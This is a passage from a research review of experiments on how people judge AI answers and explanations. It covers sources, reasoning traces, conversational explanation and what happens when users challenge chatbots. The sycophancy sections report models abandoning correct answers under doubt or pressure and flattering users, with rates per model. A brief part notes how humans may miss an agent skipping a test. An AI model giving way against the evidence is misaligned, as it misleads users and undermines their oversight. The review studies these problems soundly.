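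Guided reasoning produced the largest immediate gains in accuracy and confidence, but people who searched for themselves kept their improvement best over time. The best design may therefore depend on whether the aim is to improve the immediate decision or the user's lasting ability. The experiment measured how well people judged claims, which is a different skill from recognising an AI's mistakes. Still, checking a claim independently is one of the few ways to catch errors that an AI presents confidently.

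Users also have to put up with a design long enough to benefit from it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people used a chatbot that gave answers and others used the same chatbot instructed to encourage reflection instead. The median completion time was almost identical, at 9 minutes 49 seconds with answers and 9 minutes 48 seconds with reflection. But 70% of the people given answers finished the experiment attentively, compared with 65% of those encouraged to reflect.

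If the least patient people leave the group using a reflective design, those who remain may be more careful thinkers than the people in the other group, and would make better decisions with any chatbot. This can make the design look better than it is. Outside an experiment, impatient users can easily switch to a chatbot that just gives them the answer.

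## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Chatbots usually give reasons without being asked. Those reasons may not accurately describe how the chatbot produced its answer, but readers can still treat them as grounds for believing it. They also give readers more to check than the bars and highlighted words in the classifier experiments. If a chatbot writes that Brazil has about 213 million people, a reader can look that up or compare it with the rest of the answer. But the sentence makes the chatbot sound informed even if the answer is wrong, so written reasons could make errors easier or harder to catch.

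### Explanations and sources for factual questions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 US adults each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictitious language model called Theta. ChatGPT had written Theta's answers and explanations in advance, and the AI search engine Perplexity had supplied links to sources. Participants didn't know that Theta was right on four of the eight questions. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three sources, or with both.

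| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

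Explanations made people accept more right answers (up 11 percentage points) and more wrong ones (up about 5), and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant. This is good evidence that sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although people who saw only sources still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

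People who saw only sources answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, the best result of the four conditions, but this doesn't show that a chatbot should leave out explanations. If people accepted answers at the same rates as in the experiment, but from a model that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct about 69% of the time with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. Sources alone would beat the combination only if the model were right less than about 57% of the time, and few people would keep using such an inaccurate chatbot.

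Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when it included an explanation. Explanations raised people's confidence in their final answers by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which could have alerted readers to the errors. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planned the inconsistencies, which occurred on only three questions, and those questions may have differed from the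 rest in other ways. Still, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself, so at least some people were checking whether the explanations made sense.

### Whether people open the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. On questions that Theta got wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who left the sources closed and about 20% when no sources were available. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. They also spent about twice as long on the question and still followed the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate.

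Citing a source can also make an answer look credible to people who never open the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Each reply came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to web pages relevant to the reply, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions, which could be about an unrelated topic.

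People trusted replies with citations more, even when the citations were random, although random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one. People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 replies (9.8%), where checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Those who checked tended to trust the reply less, but the experiment can't show whether checking made people suspicious or suspicious people were more likely to check.

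Ding and colleagues measured only trust, so they don't show that random citations lead people to accept more wrong answers. But their result limits what we can conclude from the Theta experiment, where the benefit of sources depended on the sources being good. Bad sources would still make answers seem more credible, and only the minority of people who look at them would notice that they were bad.

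One response is to do some of the checking for the reader. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from the source papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. In a test, 26 researchers at NASA each edited two texts of about 300 words that a language model had written about Mars missions, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary source citations for the other.

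| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft kept (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly, but the researchers kept just as much of the text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface in about 20 minutes left people little energy for editing. Their measure of reliance counts how many words people changed, not whether they corrected the errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether people edited any better. Someone who fixed one false number would look more reliant than someone who rewrote a sound paragraph.

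### One-sided explanations, two-sided explanations and reasoning traces

Many questions can't be answered by looking up a source. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems that people could follow but mostly couldn't solve. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI was right on four, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

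Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw a one-sided explanation, which a model had written afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. A third saw a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against the answer. A fourth saw the full reasoning trace of the model, DeepSeek-R1, and the fifth saw a short summary of that trace.

The paper reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because the AI was right half the time, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers accepted:

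wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Without an explanation, precision was 53.3% and recall 60.9%, so people accepted 60.9% × 46.7 / 53.3, or about 53%, of the wrong answers.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 0.46 |
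| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 0.32 |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 0.57 |

The acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report directly differ from these by less than one and a half points.

They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for traces don't fit this conclusion. If traces were only persuasive, acceptance should have risen by similar amounts for right and wrong answers. Instead it rose by 15 points for right answers and by about 2 for wrong ones (or not at all, according to the directly reported rates). People who saw traces judged as many answers correctly as people who saw two-sided explanations, and their d′ (a measure of how well they told right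 answers from wrong ones) was slightly higher. The main difference was that people who saw traces were more willing to accept answers.

The paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47%, compared with 42% for traces and 41% for two-sided explanations.

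Participants' ratings suggest how traces could have helped them judge the AI's answers. People accepted 87% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and 36% when they said it hadn't. We calculate from other rates in the paper that 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign that the answer was wrong. People rated one-sided explanations as helpful more often than traces (83% compared with 57%), so they saw this sign less often with one-sided explanations.

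These results don't prove that traces work, because each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is therefore roughly 13 points, and wider if some people are more trusting than others. The 15-point rise for traces only just exceeds this margin, and the drop of 6 or 7 points in wrong answers accepted with two-sided explanations is well within it. The data are about equally consistent with two-sided explanations being best and with traces being just as good.

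Earlier work gives some support to two-sided explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 people check factual claims. People who read a model's one-sided explanation were about as accurate as people who read search results, and faster, but they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than people who read search results. That study was even smaller, with only 16 people in each group. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations, which were sometimes two-sided, had similarly mixed results.

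These results may be modest partly because the case against an answer is often generic. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the reasons for doubting the AI's correct solution to a calculus problem were a list of mistakes that someone might have made, such as misusing a symmetry rule. A model can produce a list like that for any answer, and the list will lower acceptance of correct and incorrect answers alike unless the reader can tell whether the AI actually made any of those mistakes.

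If the figures are right, which format is better depends on the AI's accuracy and how much harm each kind of mistake does. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, people who behaved the same way would judge about 70% of answers correctly with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations would be better where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

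### Displayed reasoning and what the reader knows

In the exam experiment, the AI had more relevant knowledge than its users. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested the opposite case, in which users have a fact that the AI lacks. Acting as hiring managers, 752 people judged invented job candidates. A formula had already sorted the candidates into "hire" and "no hire". Participants studied ten past decisions to learn the pattern, then decided on each new candidate both before and after seeing a recommendation from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

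For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered more in the formula than either education or experience. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, while the others also saw reasoning, either one line of argument or three that reached the same conclusion.

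| Reasoning shown | Final agreement with the AI, same information | Final agreement with the AI, participants know more | Gain in accuracy from the extra fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Reading the AI's reasoning increased participants' agreement with it most when they had the best grounds for disagreeing. Participants became more willing to overrule the AI once they had more information than it did, but less so if they had read its reasoning. The amount of reasoning made no clear difference, so shortening it wouldn't solve the problem.

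The effect is small, however, and the last column may overstate it. The AI's reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, where following the AI was a good idea, so they started from a higher level and had less to gain from the extra fact. The increase in agreement on the last 20 candidates is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on that starting point. Agreement probably increased because the reasoning covered education and experience at length but couldn't include personality, which kept readers' attention on the facts that mattered less.

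Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice faults in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of this reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

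| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People were good at spotting contradictions and made-up information, which appropriately lowered their trust. But the question prompted them to look for errors, and chatbots don't do that, so people reading for their own purposes would probably catch fewer. Missing steps were much harder to notice. When Park and colleagues used another model to examine the reasoning of six real systems, missing steps were the most common fault, appearing in roughly 56–68% of cases, though some of those steps may have been too obvious to need stating.

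People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as people who read intact reasoning. Trust was also closely correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82), and people who agreed more reported fewer errors. People may be less critical of reasoning that supports a conclusion they favor, or finding an error may make them agree less with the verdict. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because readers already have their own opinions on moral questions.

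The researchers also varied the tone. People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used words like "might" and 40.5% of the time when it used words like "definitely", though trust barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But the rates for the different tones average about 46%, which is close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% average for the three faulty kinds, so they appear to include false alarms on intact reasoning. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors, but these rates alone don't show that it made them worse at telling faulty reasoning from intact reasoning.

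### Advice from several kinds of data

An AI can also explain its advice by reporting what it concluded from each kind of evidence. In the car-price experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The written explanations had effects similar to those in the Theta experiment. The researchers also tested a display of two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details.

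The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time both when the two assessments agreed and when they conflicted. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct, but participants treated it as evidence.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Assessments agree, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% |
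| Assessments conflict, hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Assessments conflict, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% |

People followed more advice of both kinds when they saw two assessments agree, but seeing the assessments conflict had no effect. Inconsistent explanations did reduce overreliance in the Theta experiment, where a reader who saw that 213 million isn't two thirds of 430 million could tell that the answer was wrong. Conflicting assessments, such as photographs that suggest a fair price and mileage that suggests an unfair one, show only that the case is difficult.

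In a real system, agreement between assessments might well predict accuracy, and people would then be sensible to rely on it. Agreement would still be weaker evidence than it looks here, because both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

### Written rationales for experienced evaluators

Most of these participants were online workers with little experience of the task. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 evaluators screen submissions to an innovation competition at MIT. They compared screening with no AI, with an AI recommendation to pass or reject, and with such a recommendation plus a written rationale.

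Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendation, with or without a rationale, made better decisions than those without AI help. Rationales made evaluators follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions more than the recommendation alone did. This matches the classifier meta-analyses, in which most of the benefit came from the AI's answer. The rationales that swayed people most were persuasive narratives that were consistent across the judging criteria, but a rationale for a wrong recommendation can also have these qualities.

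According to the abstract, rationales may also have led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. Press accounts present this as the main finding. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that explained recommendations may lead to worse decisions than unexplained ones. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's blog post, says that rationales removed all the benefit of the AI's advice. This claim contradicts the paper's more reliable statement that both AI conditions outperformed unaided screening.

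Okoone adds that the experiment judged decisions correct or incorrect by the opinion of four experts. Nobody yet knows whether the rejected inventions would have succeeded. If the experts also favoured conventional ideas, the experiment would understate the harm from rejecting unusual ones.

### Which classifier findings carry over

The clearest recurring finding is that explanations make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. It appears with factual questions, hiring, car prices and innovation screening, and probably with one-sided explanations of exam problems. Two studies weakly suggest that written explanations raise acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, which would be an improvement on the highlighted words in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Neither study establishes the difference.

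Explanations that only argue for the answer again add little to people's judgement, but sources help. This is the main change from the earlier experiments, and it fits Fok and Weld's thesis about verifiability, since few classifiers could link to a reliable page, whereas chatbots can when the answer is already in print. The improvement is limited because people rarely open the links; as in the maze experiments, checking has to be worth the effort.

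Earlier experiments gave mixed evidence on whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence. Experiments with language models give clearer evidence. Random citations still raise trust, and three lines of argument persuade no better than one. But readers do react to contradictions and made-up claims in the text, sometimes strongly, though they tend to miss omissions.

A change in trust still doesn't always change behaviour. The NASA researchers trusted the model less but kept just as much of its text. A person's own knowledge also still matters more than the interface. One extra fact about each job candidate improved accuracy by at least 15 points, whereas displaying the AI's reasoning changed agreement by at most 4 points.

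People still tend to do worse with an AI than the AI does alone. With explanations and separate assessments, participants in the car-price experiment were right 67% of the time, while the AI was right 75%. In the Theta experiment, people with sources did slightly better than Theta, but Theta was no better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues' participants made sensible use of confidence scores that matched the classifier's accuracy. A chatbot more often conveys confidence through its wording, which may not match its accuracy. It remains untested whether people could use feedback on outcomes to learn when to believe a language model's explanations. The factual, hiring and car-price experiments gave participants no such feedback.

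#### Open-ended answers

In nearly all these experiments, participants judged a single answer, such as yes or no, hire or reject, or fair or overpriced. People more often ask chatbots for a plan, a summary or advice, which can be partly right, so measuring how often they accept the answer isn't enough. The NASA study came closest to testing this kind of use because its participants edited whole texts, but it didn't record which errors they fixed. A better test would put known errors in long answers, then count how many errors participants fix and how many correct passages they make worse.

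#### Highly accurate models

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong in a quarter to half of the cases, far more often than people would tolerate in a tool they use daily. Researchers need frequent errors to study how people react to them. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, someone who answers 50 questions in a 20-minute session will see about one error, which is too few to measure their reactions.

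With such a model, explanations that simply increase acceptance would raise accuracy, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, people would also have less reason to check. If a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking gains an average of 1 cent when the model is right 98% of the time, compared with 10 cents when it is right 80% of the time. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that similarly concludes that employers may have to pay more to motivate people to oversee an AI as it becomes more reliable. None of the experiments above tested whether an explanation makes checking easy enough to offset the weaker incentive.

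#### Agents that work for hours

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, writing code and running it, and may work for hours before anyone looks at the result. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish three ways in which people oversee agents: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it. Participants in these experiments judged a finished answer with about a page of reasons, usually within a minute or two, so they did none of these at length.

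Ghosh and colleagues' study of prompts about AI plans comes closest to testing how people review an agent's work, though its participants reviewed a short plan and a draft. An agent's record of its work could run to hundreds of pages, and an early mistake could affect everything after it. Readers who overlook a missing step in one paragraph of reasoning will probably find it harder to notice that an agent skipped a test three hours earlier. But users can check an agent's work in ways they can't check a paragraph, such as by running the code or opening the file, and may be able to judge the result without reading the agent's account of how it got there.

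## What happens when users question a language model

Participants in the experiments with written explanations could only accept or reject the reasons they saw. Even in the Theta experiment, where people could write a follow-up question, nobody got a reply. Chatbot users can ask why, ask for a source or object that the answer is wrong. This could fix one weakness of ready-made explanations, which may address questions the reader doesn't have.

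### What people want to ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a bank of questions that users might ask about an AI system. They started from the questions that existing explanation methods could answer. In interviews, they then asked 20 designers and related staff working on AI products at IBM what their users wanted to know. The bank has nine types of question, shown here with invented examples about a system that advises on loans.

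| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | What records did the system learn from? |
| Output | What should I do with its score? |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? |
| How | How does it judge applicants in general? |
| Why | Why did it refuse this applicant? |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve her? |
| What if | What would it advise if she earned more? |
| How to be that | What is the least she could change to get approval? |
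| How to still be this | How much could her income rise before the advice changed? |

The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the nine types covered 124 of them. Some of the others were about how the system would change over time or what a term in an explanation meant.

Questions about why the system made a particular prediction came up for every product, usually after a surprising result. Surprised users tend to want to know why the AI didn't give the answer they expected, which common explanation methods don't show. One interviewee, who worked on a tool for managing sales stock, complained that LIME would attribute a garment's poor expected sales to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would do better. Liao and colleagues argue that explanations should be interactive because users need to ask that second question.

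The interviewees often ranked performance last among the types of question, and some feared that accuracy figures would confuse people or put them off. But users need to know how often a system is wrong to judge how far to rely on it. The interviewees build products, and Liao and colleagues note that product teams mostly worry about users trusting a system too little. Users might rank the questions differently, but *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few studies that had used the question bank to ask them.

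### Explanation by conversation

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used the question bank to build a system that people could question, and tested it at Delft University of Technology with 306 participants. Each participant used 11 facts about each of ten loan applicants, such as income and credit history, to judge whether the applicant was creditworthy. They gave an answer, saw the prediction of an AI that was right in 70% of cases, and could then change their answer.

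A control group saw only the prediction. A second group also had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP values, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for testing altered applications. A third group got the same five methods through a scripted chat, where they picked questions from buttons. A fourth group used a version of this chat that steered them towards the facts they had said mattered in their own first decision. In a follow-up comparison, a fifth group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which ran the suitable method and explained the result in fluent prose.

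He and colleagues expected the scripted chat to improve understanding, trust and appropriate reliance compared with the dashboard. They report gains in understanding and trust in their abstract, but the chat and the dashboard did not differ statistically significantly on either. People with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the AI as easier to understand and predict than the control group did.

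The effect on reliance was much clearer. The table's first column of results shows how often people kept a right answer when the AI's was wrong. The next two columns are calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and agreement. They include cases where the person had agreed with the AI from the start.

| | Kept own right answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Average time |
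|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 57% | 76% | 70% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 86% | 85% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 90% | 87% | 52 minutes |
| Steered chat | 26% | 85% | 85% | 45 minutes |
| Language model | 11% | 87% | 93% | 62 minutes |

People given any kind of explanation gave up more of their own right answers than the control group did. With the language model they kept only 11% of them, significantly fewer than with the dashboard. Each person saw only about three wrong predictions, so these scores are rough, but the differences from the control group are large. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. It ranged from 62% to 67%, below the AI's 70%, even though people who questioned the language model spent nearly three times as long as the control group.

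They also understood the AI less well. Participants named the three facts that mattered most to each decision, and He and colleagues compared these lists with the SHAP ranking. The language-model group's lists matched the ranking less well than those of any other group that had explanations. He and colleagues suspect that conversation strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate how well they understand something, but did not test this directly.

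The assistant in this experiment explained a separate classifier's predictions using methods for analyzing that classifier. An ordinary chatbot usually has no such methods for explaining its own answers.

### Asking for sources, steps and confidence

Before their experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Each question had a definite answer. One, for example, was whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. In the first part, people could converse with ChatGPT as they liked. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them.

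In the second part, participants answered the same questions again and had to use follow-up prompts. Kim and colleagues suggested asking for a step-by-step explanation, for sources or for the model's confidence, or challenging the answer with "I think you are wrong. Try again". In 44 of the 47 completed second attempts, participants gave the same final answer as before. In the other three, they changed a wrong answer to a right one. In two of those three, ChatGPT itself gave the right answer the second time, which might have happened without the follow-up prompts, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

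Asking follow-up questions changed people's confidence more often than it changed their answers. Confidence rose in 19 of the 47 cases and fell in eight. Some participants said they felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, which is poor evidence that the answer is right if the model repeats its mistakes.

Asking for sources worked best for exposing errors. Across both parts, people answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the error only after looking at the sources. But people who checked sources still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of 30 cases.

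In the other four successes, ChatGPT gave no sources, and people checked its answers in other ways, such as asking repeatedly about a single fact. This can work because it may produce a contradiction, which proves that at least one statement is false, although consistent replies are much weaker evidence that a statement is true. When ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, one participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer.

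These numbers come from 16 people, too few to show how well each kind of question works in general, and Kim and colleagues present them only as context for the larger experiment. Still, the numbers suggest that a follow-up question helps when it produces something the user can check.

### How models respond to a challenge

A user who asks "Are you sure?" isn't requesting anything they can check. The question would still be useful if models kept right answers and dropped wrong ones, but sycophancy, the tendency to give way against the evidence, makes them drop right answers too. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) distinguishes revisions prompted by new content from those that aren't. It treats revising an answer because of a good argument as rational, and revising it because the user sounds certain as a response to social pressure.

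*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured how often one Qwen and one Llama model changed their answers when challenged. The challenges included expressions of doubt without an argument, appeals to authority and emotional appeals. The models switched to a wrong answer 41.8% and 43.1% of the time when their first answer was right, but to the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time when it was wrong.

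*Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a simple condition for when challenging a model improves its answers. Suppose the model is right at first with probability *a*, drops right answers at rate *k* and corrects wrong ones at rate *c*. Its accuracy after the challenge is

*a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The challenge therefore gains (1 − *a*)*c* and loses *ak*, so it helps only if

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*)

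For the two small models, this threshold is about 23% and 25%, so challenging every answer would improve their accuracy only on questions so hard that they got at least three quarters wrong.

Both rates depend on how much the model writes before giving its final answer. *Room to Reconsider* tested an uninformative challenge in three settings with Qwen models. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points when replies were limited to 96 tokens, a short paragraph, but rose by 3.8 to 5.7 points when the limit was 1,024 tokens. A challenge can therefore make a model work through the question again, and a user who asks it to redo the problem in full probably has a better chance of getting a correct answer than one who accepts a one-line apology.

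Larger and newer models also change their answers when users push back, but they differ in which kinds of pushback affect them. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. After a model had judged whether an action was wrong, a scripted user either stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or expressed mild doubt without taking a side. Models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, so Huang and Zhang subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when the user only asked for them again.

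| Model | Extra changes after an opposing opinion | Extra changes after mild doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

GPT-5 mini looked firm under mild doubt but less so when given opinions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts under either kind of pressure. Across the models, both kinds of pressure had effects nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model gave different verdicts when asked repeatedly than on stories where it always gave the same one.

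Huang and Zhang did not treat the consensus verdicts that come with the moral stories as the truth, so the figures show how far models shifted their answers, not whether they were wrong to do so. They also used arithmetic problems, where a changed answer is either a correction or an error. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any new working. A single "flip rate" would count both the same.

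A user with a persuasive but mistaken argument can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible arguments for wrong ones, and found that the models were more likely to give way on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics. In law, a lay user would also struggle to tell whether the model was right to give way.

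### Wording an opinion as a question

A user can influence a model's answer before challenging it. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. They rewrote each question in ten ways that expressed a view, from a plain statement to "I am convinced that...", which made 440 prompts including the originals. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the prompts, and two language models scored the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

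Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to prompts not phrased as questions scored 24 percentage points higher. Replies were more sycophantic when the user expressed more certainty, and when the prompt said "I believe" rather than "the user believes". Having the model rewrite a statement as a question before replying reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

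The advice is easy to follow, but the experiment shows only that following it makes replies less flattering and agreeable. Dubois and colleagues could not test whether questions also produce more accurate replies, because the topics had no clear answers. Phrasing a message as a question doesn't remove all pressure either. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer still suggests that the user has doubts.

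### One exchange worked through

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her boiler's warranty remains valid if an independent engineer services it. The chatbot answers yes. When she types "Are you sure?", it apologises and replies that the warranty would lapse.

She now knows that one of the two answers is wrong. The change also suggests that the model was unsure, since pressure changes models' answers most on questions where those answers already vary. Both are good reasons to look the matter up. But the new answer can't be based on information from her, because her message contained none about boilers or warranties. The model may have reconsidered the question properly, given way to her doubt, or happened to produce a different answer this time. She can't tell which from the apology, and the new reasons may not help either, since Chua and Evans found that the user's doubt hardly ever appears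 in the reasons models give.

Which answer she should believe depends on how the model behaves when challenged. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions like hers correctly. When challenged, one changes its answers at about the rates measured for the small Qwen model. The other is an invented model that usually changes its answer for good reason.

| | Model that gives way | Model that corrects itself |
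|---|---|---|
| Right first answers dropped | 42% | 5% |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 12.5% | 50% |
| Chance the new answer is right, if it changes | 7% | 71% |
| Chance the first answer is right, if it stays | 73% | 88% |

The first model drops about 34 right answers and corrects two or three wrong ones, so when it changes an answer, the original was nearly always right. The second drops four right answers and corrects ten wrong ones, so its new answer is usually better. The woman sees the same apology from both. Even a firm reply can mislead her. The first model is more likely to drop a right answer than a wrong one, so the answers it keeps after she questions them are less reliable (73% correct) than its answers were before (80%).

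She would learn more by asking which warranty clause covers servicing and then reading it in her own copy. If the clause requires an approved engineer, the second answer is right, regardless of why the model changed its answer.

### How often people check

In real conversations, people seem to question answers fairly often but seldom get much to inspect. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified 28.7% of those replies as either challenging the answer or checking it, for instance by asking for a source.

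Biswas and Lin counted only answers that received a reply, so the 28.7% rate doesn't apply to everything chatbots tell people. People who share their conversations may also not be typical. Rates varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the tenth with the most questioning had rates of about 71% or more. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) or information (12%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%). In technical work, a failed command may alert the user to a mistake, but a false sentence in a draft gives no similar warning.

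The answers gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or other authorities, though a small audit suggests the true figure may be nearer 21%. Only 1.33% contained a written web address. Most of the checking that Biswas and Lin could count consisted of users asking the same chatbot that had made the claim. The records leave out clicks on links and searches in another window, so some people who appeared simply to accept an answer may have verified it elsewhere.

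Younger users may question chatbots much less. In *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 each used ChatGPT 3.5 to investigate six science problems. They could ask as many questions as they wanted, but only 14 pupils asked any follow-up questions, and those 14 asked 22 in total.

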